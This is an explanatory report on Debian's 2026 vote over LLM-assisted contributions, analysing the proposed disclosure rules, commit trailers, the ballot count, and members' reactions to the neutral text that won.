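Under Debian's packaging manual, a package that breaks a "must" is generally unfit for the archive, while one that breaks a "should" has a bug but may still be acceptable. If members had read the proposals in the second sense, the missing label on an undisclosed LLM patch would have counted as a bug, but Debian wouldn't automatically have removed the patch. Neither proposer said whether he intended this reading, and neither set a penalty for failing to disclose.

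Other readers also took the softer wording for a requirement. Open Source For You (2026) described one option as acceptance with "mandatory disclosure". Wouter Verhelst, on grep.be, saw "requests and requirements to mark" LLM work in Frost's cautious text, which states that disclosure is not required. The same thing had happened with the Linux kernel's guidance, under which AI-assisted contributions "should" carry a tag. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, summarized this as "We now require disclosure". Conscientious contributors would therefore probably have treated "should" as an obligation, but reluctant ones could have pointed out that it wasn't.

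Lucas Nussbaum's disclosure rule also became much broader between February and August. In his February draft, he proposed that contributors should disclose a tool when a significant portion of their work came from it "without manual modification". Someone who generated a 200-line script and then reworked it throughout could have argued that the rule did not apply. The August text covers work "generated or substantially assisted by a tool", so editing the script would not remove the need to disclose.

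The February draft suggested marking messages with a label such as "[AI-Generated]" that programs could recognise and filter. In August, Nussbaum loosened this rule: he let contributors choose the form of the disclosure and asked only that it be clearly visible to its audience.

### Why do reviewers want to know?

Mahinovs opposed the bans but saw a use for disclosure, because others would then know to watch for different kinds of mistakes. For example, a reviewer who knows that a model wrote a copyright file might check every name in it against the source instead of only a few.

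Kernel developers gave similar reasons in July, when they argued over a proposal to drop their disclosure rule. One developer used the information to decide how to review a patch and how soon. Another agreed and had no interest in collecting statistics. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected to dropping the disclosure tag because it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of projects' contribution guidelines, also identifies helping reviewers as the main reason for disclosure.

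Disclosure also lets people who object to LLMs avoid LLM-assisted work, which was Frost's stated reason for encouraging disclosure. It also leaves a record of where LLMs were used. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post criticising the kernel's change of policy, warns that without labels nobody will be able to tell whether LLM-written code caused a defect. The post also predicts that companies will be able to ignore the kernel's licence. That is too strong, because human authors keep their copyright with or without labels, though missing records could make that copyright harder to prove.

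### How a commit trailer works

The usual way to disclose LLM use in code is a commit trailer. Many Debian packagers use Git, which saves each set of changes as a "commit" together with a message describing it. A trailer is a line at the end of that message with a name, a colon and a value, so both people and programs can read it. An invented commit to a Debian package might have this message:

```
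Update watch file for new download page

The old pattern no longer matched upstream's file names.

Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests]
```

The words in square brackets follow an idea of Ryabitsev's. In a message that Mauro Carvalho Chehab quoted, Ryabitsev reported that it was easy to teach his coding agent to add such notes about how he had used it. Another kernel developer found the tag "pretty useless" without them, because the same tag could mean that an LLM had translated the commit message or that it had written everything and the contributor didn't understand any of it.

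A program could search a package's history for such lines and list every LLM-assisted change. If a court ruled against a particular tool's output, that list would help only if the trailers also named the tool. Somebody who downloads a Debian source package doesn't necessarily get its Git history, which may be why Bécue also mentioned putting the marking in the changelog, a file inside the package. Other people can also remove trailers. When Corbet circulated Brauner's proposal to simplify the kernel's tag, he noted that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them.

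Haber had suggested a more informative approach in a February message to Debian's voting list. He wrote that he would like contributors to commit the LLM's raw output, so that others could see "how big the human part in the final product is". Contributors would commit the model's version first and their edited version second, and Git could then show what they had changed.

Unlike a trailer, this would show a reviewer whether the contributor had corrected anything and give a copyright lawyer evidence of what the contributor wrote. It would also have helped with Spreemann's ban, which might have allowed a sufficiently rewritten patch.

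But the method suits someone who asks for a piece of code once and then edits it. A person working with an agent may alternate with it fifty times in an afternoon, and it would be hard to separate the person's work from the agent's. The raw output would also remain in the public history, so if it contained a function copied from a proprietary program, Debian could still be distributing that function after the contributor had removed it from the final version. Haber called the idea interesting but didn't include it in Proposal E, where he made even a simple label optional.

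### Why would contributors keep quiet?

Mahinovs criticized Frost's cautious text, which made disclosure voluntary and left maintainers free to refuse contributions. He thought disclosure could lead maintainers to reject good work, and he expected contributors to stay silent about using LLMs so that a valuable change, such as a security patch, wouldn't be pointlessly rejected.

Frost had tried to prevent this by calling disclosure a courtesy that didn't subject the work to different standards. But Frost also allowed maintainers to reject a patch because of its label, which is applying a different standard. Hertzog's hope that maintainers could keep LLM work out of their own packages has the same problem, because they can only refuse work they know about, and contributors will tell them less if they refuse more often.

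A ban may disrupt security patching less than Mahinovs feared. A maintainer who won't accept an LLM-written fix can still read the report, confirm the fault and write a fix herself. Users would wait longer for the fix, which matters if attackers already know about the vulnerability.

Contributors may also fear how others will treat them. In February, Nussbaum complained of attacks on members who admitted using AI. Hertzog was glad the vote was secret and hesitated twice before publishing his views because he was afraid of alienating friends in Debian.

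*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment that offers some reassurance about disclosure, because it detected no penalty when a commit message told reviewers that AI had been used. The same reviewers rated identical code lower when they believed a junior developer had written it. However, the participants came from a population where AI use was already normal, and the disclosure described AI as a tool, not the author. Some Debian members consider LLM use unethical, so the result may not hold there. The bias against juniors is also worrying for newcomers, who might face suspicion both for being inexperienced and for using AI.

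### Where does assistance begin?

Contributors who are willing to follow a rule still have to know what it covers. Bécue let contributors decide whether to mark their use of line completion, because someone using Copilot may not realise that it involves a generative model. He advised them to add the marking when in doubt.

A kernel developer set out the problem in more detail by listing seven ways to use an LLM on a patch:

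1. Have it write the whole patch in one go.
2. Have it write the patch, then review every line.
3. Explore possible designs with it, then write the patch by hand.
4. Have it debug or reproduce a fault, then write the fix by hand.
5. Have it review a handwritten patch.
6. Research existing code with it.
7. Learn something from the AI summary above Google's search results.

The developer used the tag for the first two and hoped most people would agree that the last two didn't need it. The developer thought that tagging the middle three would label practically every patch as LLM-assisted.

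Jackson's "any use" covers all seven, so a packager who read Google's AI summary while fixing a bug would have had to disclose it or face discipline. Nussbaum's rule clearly covers the first two and could cover the fourth, if finding the fault was most of the work. Bécue's advice to mark doubtful cases could cover most of the list. A reviewer gains little from a label that appears on nearly every patch, so Nussbaum's threshold is the most useful of the three, even though people could disagree about what counts as "substantially".

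Nussbaum saw little point in distinguishing kinds of LLM use, with one possible exception. He told Debian's voting list that he was open to explicitly excluding "vibe coding", by which he meant having an LLM generate a program and never really looking at the code. But he thought his requirement that contributors understand their work already covered it, and that such code could be useful in demonstrations.

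### How often do people disclose?

Disclosure rules are common in open source. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* surveyed 281 policies and found that 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% expressly make disclosure optional, and 46.6% give no explicit guidance. Haber also made disclosure expressly optional, which put Debian in the smallest group, along with Python.

Disclosures are much rarer. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the 2026 pull requests of eight scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests carried a disclosure. The median was 0.43% in eleven quantum computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure. These figures don't measure compliance directly, because nobody knows how many of the other pull requests involved AI. One person can also skew them.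 In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145.

Instructions to coding agents support the same conclusion. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the files containing these instructions and found that, among projects with rules for commit messages, 3.5% required agents to credit AI and 7.4% prohibited it. Some of the projects that prohibited it may only want to keep advertising out of their history, as Brauner did. For pull requests, more projects required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

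The Linux kernel provides the longest test of a rule like Nussbaum's. It's FOSS reported that Sasha Levin, who promised to write the policy after a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, did not commit to enforcing it. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) studied the kernel's history with what he disclosed was extensive help from Claude. He found that developers declared AI involvement in only six fixes to older code in the last quarter of 2025, before the policy took effect, and in 2,457 of 8,183 (30%) between July and September 2026.

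So an unpoliced rule can produce many disclosures. But the disclosure rate across all kernel work was only about 10% in the development cycle for version 7.3, and according to the commit that ended the rule on 13 October 2026, "actual LLM use is far more widespread". Beale says maintainers had concluded that the tag gave them no reliable signal. An unlabelled patch might come from someone who had used no LLM or someone who hadn't bothered to mention using one.

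Kernel maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. According to a report on their discussion that LPAR quoted, they favoured moving this information to the cover letter, the note that introduces a series of patches to reviewers. This suits people who need the information only while deciding how to review the patches.

The same solution would help Debian less. A newcomer could disclose LLM use to the Developer who checks her package, but most Developers upload without a reviewer, so nobody would read their cover letters. The people who need the information may be those who take over a package or investigate a licence complaint years later. Under Haber's text, they will have whatever trailers the previous maintainer chose to write. Pogorelec (2026) observed in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* that reviewers, too, still have only the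 changes themselves to judge by.

Debian could get more disclosures without a new rule by making them nearly effortless. Ryabitsev's agent is instructed to write its own disclosure trailer, and Debian could put the same instruction in the packaging guidance Benencia wanted for agents. Contributors who paste code from a chatbot would still have to remember to add the trailer themselves.

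## What did the vote decide, and what does it show about the arguments?

Haber's Proposal E, the neutral text, beat each of the other seven proposals head to head. Nussbaum's Proposal B, the conditional permission, came closest, losing by 203 votes to 148. Debian (2026) counted 425 ballots, so about 41% of the 1,045 Developers voted. Techzine's *Debian project will not ban the use of AI* slightly overstates the number of valid votes as nearly 450.

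### How did Debian count the ballots?

Each voter ranked the eight proposals and "None of the above". Hertzog published his ranking two days before voting closed. He put Proposals B and D at the top, then F and H, then E, then "None of the above", and last the three he regarded as bans, G, A and C.

A proposal had to pass two tests to win. The first was a quorum, which Debian's constitution (Debian, 2022) sets at 1.5 times the square root of the number of Developers. That came to 48.5, so at least 49 voters had to rank a proposal above None of the above. All eight proposals met the quorum easily, since even Geiger's ban had 144 such votes.

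Most proposals also needed more voters to rank them above "None of the above" than below it. Geiger wanted to amend the Social Contract, so his ban needed more than three times as many voters ranking it above as below. Hertzog's ranking would have counted for five proposals in this test and against the other three.

Debian then compared the remaining proposals in pairs. For example, a ballot in Hertzog's order counted as one vote for B over E and one for E over G. Ballots that expressed no preference between two options didn't count in that comparison, so only 351 of the 425 ballots counted between B and E.

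An option that beats every other option wins. Debian also has a procedure for circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but didn't need it this time.

| Proposal | Above / below None of the above | Passed? | Votes for it / for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the ban | 144 / 257 | No | 115 / 287 |
| B, the conditional permission | 267 / 139 | Yes | 148 / 203 |
| C, the call to reject LLMs | 176 / 230 | No | 127 / 272 |
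| D, the guidelines | 259 / 146 | Yes | 115 / 232 |
| E, the neutral text | 281 / 126 | Yes | – |
| F, the cautious text | 276 / 133 | Yes | 130 / 210 |
| G, the ban on LLM output | 213 / 192 | Yes | 139 / 251 |
| H, the climate statement | 225 / 176 | Yes | 154 / 244 |

Geiger's ban would have failed even under a simple majority, so the 3:1 rule didn't defeat it. Under that rule, it needed support from 301 of the 401 voters who ranked it above or below None of the above, and it got fewer than half that many. Jackson's Proposal C needed only a simple majority, which Verhelst, writing on grep.be, had expected to give it a better chance than the ban. It came closer to its target but still finished 54 votes behind None of the above. Neither failure affected who won, because Haber's text beat both proposals by a wide margin.

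The pairwise results put all nine options in a consistent order: E, B, F, D, H, G, None of the above, C and A. Nussbaum's conditional permission (B) took second place over Frost's cautious text (F) by only 178 votes to 173.

### Did members reject a ban?

The headline of Pogorelec's report, that Developers had rejected an LLM ban, is correct for Geiger's proposal. But Spreemann's Proposal G would also have banned LLM output from direct contributions, and voters preferred it to "None of the above" by 213 to 192. Those 213 voters were just over half of everyone who cast a ballot.

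If Spreemann's text had been the only one on the ballot, and voters had ranked it against None of the above as they did, Debian would have adopted it. That doesn't mean a majority wanted a ban. All five proposals that allowed LLM-written code beat Spreemann's, including the climate statement, by 179 to 148. Some voters may have ranked Spreemann's text above None of the above because they preferred any decision to another round of argument. With no permissive text available, opponents might have campaigned harder or voted in larger numbers.

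Members rejected a ban in the Social Contract and narrowly accepted a simpler ban on LLM output, but they preferred every permissive text to that simpler ban.

Support for Haber's and Spreemann's texts overlapped. Haber's was ranked above None of the above by 281 voters and Spreemann's by 213. Together that makes 494, or 69 more than the number of ballots, so at least 69 people must have ranked both texts that way. They could accept either a Debian that bans LLM output or one that leaves the choice to contributors.

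This overlap matters for a calculation Nussbaum made after the vote. According to messages reproduced in a hostile blog post, *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), he described the community as split 64% to 36% between the winner and the most popular ban, and 61% to 39% between the winner and the most popular option that discouraged LLMs. These percentages match Haber's results against Spreemann's ban and Levsen's climate statement.

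These percentages are accurate results of those two contests but a poor measure of how many members oppose LLMs. Hertzog is part of the 39% because his published ranking placed the climate statement above Haber's text, yet his first choices were the two proposals that most clearly accepted LLM-assisted work. The 36% may likewise include people who would have accepted Haber's text but preferred Spreemann's.

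Frost's cautious text, which also discouraged LLM use, gave contributors almost the same advice as the climate statement and beat it by 225 votes to 155. Nussbaum's own AI-assisted comparison, *Debian General Resolution*, lists Frost's text in a separate category, "Cautious-avoid", which may be why he left it out of the calculation.

### Why did people rank the proposals as they did?

Hertzog explained his ranking in more detail than most voters. He would abolish LLMs if he could, but he decided that a clear answer on whether Debian should accept LLM-assisted work mattered more than a political statement about the AI industry. This was partly because he thought Debian had grown by focusing on technical excellence and staying relatively far from politics. He also wanted to avoid dividing the project or putting off newcomers with rules that might be hard to defend in the long run.

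That led him to rank the two accepting texts first. Haber's text, which won, did not address the concerns about AI, so he ranked it below the climate statement, even though he doubted that the statement would help the climate.

Mahinovs, who is far more optimistic about AI, also called Nussbaum's conditional permission an "ok starting position". He liked that it kept each person responsible for their contributions. Two voters can therefore agree on a proposal while disagreeing about whether the world would be better off without LLMs.

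Members preferred Haber's text to Nussbaum's by 203 to 148, but this doesn't show that they rejected a disclosure rule, because the texts differed in several ways. Nussbaum asked contributors to disclose substantial LLM use, while Haber left disclosure optional. Nussbaum also explicitly allowed LLM-assisted work, attached conditions about AI companies' terms, and listed concerns about the environment and scraping. Haber did none of these things. Someone who disliked paperwork could have preferred Haber's text, and so could someone who disliked LLMs and didn't want Debian to say that it "allows" them. Hertzog preferred Nussbaum's text without mentioning contributors' disclosure.

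Other contests are no clearer. Frost made disclosure voluntary, while Nussbaum and Bécue both wrote that contributors "should" disclose. Frost lost to Nussbaum by five votes but beat Bécue by 25. If disclosure had been the main issue, he would probably have beaten both or lost to both.

Debian could have tested the question directly by putting two versions of the same text on the ballot, one with a disclosure rule and one without. This wouldn't have split the vote, because the counting method is "clone-proof". Jochen Voss's *The Debian Voting System* explains that this means a group neither gains nor loses by having several nearly identical candidates. For the same reason, Nussbaum and Bécue probably lost nothing by keeping their similar proposals separate.

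### What can't the figures show?

After a 2022 resolution, Debian stopped publishing how each member voted. Its constitution still requires the secretary to list the ballots in enough detail for anyone to check the count, and lets members confirm that theirs is included. Someone could therefore use the anonymous ballots to count the voters who accepted both Haber's and Spreemann's texts.

The vote results don't show whether the people who review newcomers' packages voted differently from those who mostly maintain their own, or whether regular LLM users voted differently from people who had never tried one. Those comparisons would help most in judging the arguments about workload and learning. The 620 Developers who didn't vote may have been content with any outcome, too busy, or tired of the subject. Contributors who aren't Developers couldn't vote, and they include most of the newcomers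 whose interests both sides claimed to have in mind.

The result also can't settle questions of fact. A majority for the neutral text doesn't make an LLM-written patch less likely to contain copied code, and Haber expressly left the legal questions open. The 225 voters who ranked the climate statement above None of the above didn't necessarily agree that climate damage is a deal-breaker.

The vote shows which policies members were prepared to adopt. They showed little support for writing a ban into Debian's most permanent document, or for adding LLM rules to the Code of Conduct backed by disciplinary action. They accepted several texts that criticised LLMs but relied on contributors' judgment, and as a group they most preferred a text that added almost no obligations.

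### What does the winning text change in practice?

The vote changes packagers' daily work very little. They can still use LLMs, and they remain responsible for the quality and licensing of what they upload. Pogorelec observed that Debian "added no new gate" and restated its existing one, human review.

Pogorelec thought this awkward because review tends to suffer when code becomes easy to produce. She cited an analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used tools such as Copilot or Claude. Line for line, the models' code was no worse than people's, but there was more of it, and the first things teams dropped were the reading and discussion that used to slow them down. A rule that contributors must understand their work helps only if they still follow it when they have ten times as much work to understand.

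She identified three provisions that have a practical effect. One limits giving confidential material to outside AI services, another calls for discussion before large automated changes, and the third takes no position on whether anyone can copyright LLM output, which leaves Debian's licensing rules as they were. The provision on automated changes largely extends an existing custom to a new kind of tool. The limits on confidential material are more useful, since a Developer might paste a confidential bug report into a chatbot without thinking of that as publishing it.

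In *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, Prakash (2026) described sharing such material as "explicitly not allowed". Haber's wording is a little softer: contributors "should ensure" it doesn't happen. But a member who leaked an embargoed report could not easily use that difference as a defence.

The text may have more effect on arguments between members than on packages. Geiger argued in his proposal that LLM-assisted contributions already violated documents Debian had ratified, and that his amendment would only remove all doubt. After the vote, it's much harder to tell a colleague that using an LLM breaks existing rules, because Debian's stated position is that it doesn't prohibit these tools. Members who stayed quiet for fear of attack can now point to that position, though they may still face criticism because Debian didn't endorse the tools either.

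### Can a maintainer still refuse LLM-assisted work?

Unlike Jackson's and Frost's proposals, Haber's text leaves this question open. Hertzog wanted a further statement to settle it in maintainers' favour.

Without a ban, Debian's constitution still gives maintainers a good case for refusing LLM-written patches. An individual Developer may "make any technical or nontechnical decision with regard to their own work", and nobody has to do work for the project, so a maintainer who doesn't want to review such a patch can decline to. Hess wrote much the same in his post about the vote, saying it would still be up to individuals to decide what they do and accept.

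A contributor whose patch was rejected could cite Haber's conclusion that generative AI is "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules" beyond Debian's usual standards. On this reading, a maintainer may reject a patch because it is badly written or untested, but not because an LLM wrote it. Debian's constitution also forbids members from actively working against decisions the project has properly made.

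The maintainer has the better argument. Haber described the standards Debian applies as a project and did not promise that any particular volunteer would accept a contribution. Declining a patch is also not the same as working against the resolution, just as declining to cook meat is not the same as stopping others from eating it.

If the dispute was about a serious bug, the contributor could take it to the Technical Committee, a group of up to eight Developers that settles technical disagreements. The committee can overrule a maintainer with a 3:1 majority, for instance by deciding that a complaint about a bug is justified and the proposed fix should go in. But it acts only as a last resort, and a maintainer could usually end the dispute by fixing the bug another way.

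Shared packages are a harder case. If three people maintain a package and one of them uses an LLM, the other two can't simply appeal to control over their own work, because the package is the third maintainer's work too. The Technical Committee may decide technical matters where Developers' responsibilities overlap, but an objection to how AI companies behave isn't obviously technical.

A team that serves the whole project would have the weakest case for refusing LLM-assisted work. If the reviewers of the NEW queue rejected every LLM-assisted package, no maintainer could add a new one to Debian, not even one willing to maintain it. The reviewers would in effect impose a policy that members had ranked below the winning option.

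### How did members react?

According to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, Haber wrote on Debian's mailing list that he regretted the loss of contributors, though he thought Debian would have lost some whichever option won. He considered it too early for a final decision, suggested revisiting the subject "in two years or so", and called the resolution a "mess" that should serve as a warning.

Nussbaum had seconded Haber's text but regretted that it didn't acknowledge concerns about the environment, copyright, free software communities and scraping. His own proposal had listed most of them. He wrote that Debian had a lot of work ahead to accommodate the "very large minority" who would have preferred to ban or discourage AI. Another member wanted the next discussion to separate LLMs that people run on their own computers from cloud services. The proposals had touched on that distinction only in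 their rules about confidential data.

At least one Developer, Antoine Le Gonidec, resigned. Le Gonidec had seconded Geiger's ban, Jackson's call to reject LLMs, Spreemann's ban on LLM output and the climate statement. In a message quoted by Prakash, Le Gonidec refused to be seen as part of Debian under the new rules and compared Debian's neutrality to collaboration with fascism. In the fuller version reproduced in the hostile blog post, Le Gonidec called the winning option the most "pro-LLM of all options" and didn't expect any other Developer to resign.

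That description partly fits Haber's text, which asked contributors for less than the other permissive proposals that set out rules for LLM use. But Haber wouldn't endorse LLM-assisted work, while Nussbaum and Bécue accepted it outright. Still, to someone who sees LLMs as a political danger, keeping the status quo is a decision in favour of LLMs.

One resignation doesn't show how many people Debian will lose. Unhappy volunteers often do less work for a year or two before they formally leave, if they leave at all. There is also no equivalent message from members who might have left if Geiger had won.

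Outside the project, some readers replying to the news on It's FOSS's X account called the system "Slopian" and "debAIn", and a few talked of switching to BSD, another family of free operating systems. Debian was more hesitant about allowing LLM-assisted work than its critics suggested. Prakash expected the decision to set a precedent that would lead more projects to embrace AI. It might persuade some undecided projects, but the Linux kernel, LLVM and Python had already permitted LLM-assisted work, while GCC had declined most of it.

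In early September, Debian's list of votes showed the LLM resolution as decided and no new one under discussion. Debian doesn't need another vote to change course, because Haber's text allows the project's position to evolve without one. Members could agree on guidance for marking commits, or on Hertzog's rule for maintainers, through ordinary discussion. Practice can also change in the meantime, as it did when automated checks began in the NEW queue in mid-October. Haber's text neither called for the checks nor prevented them.
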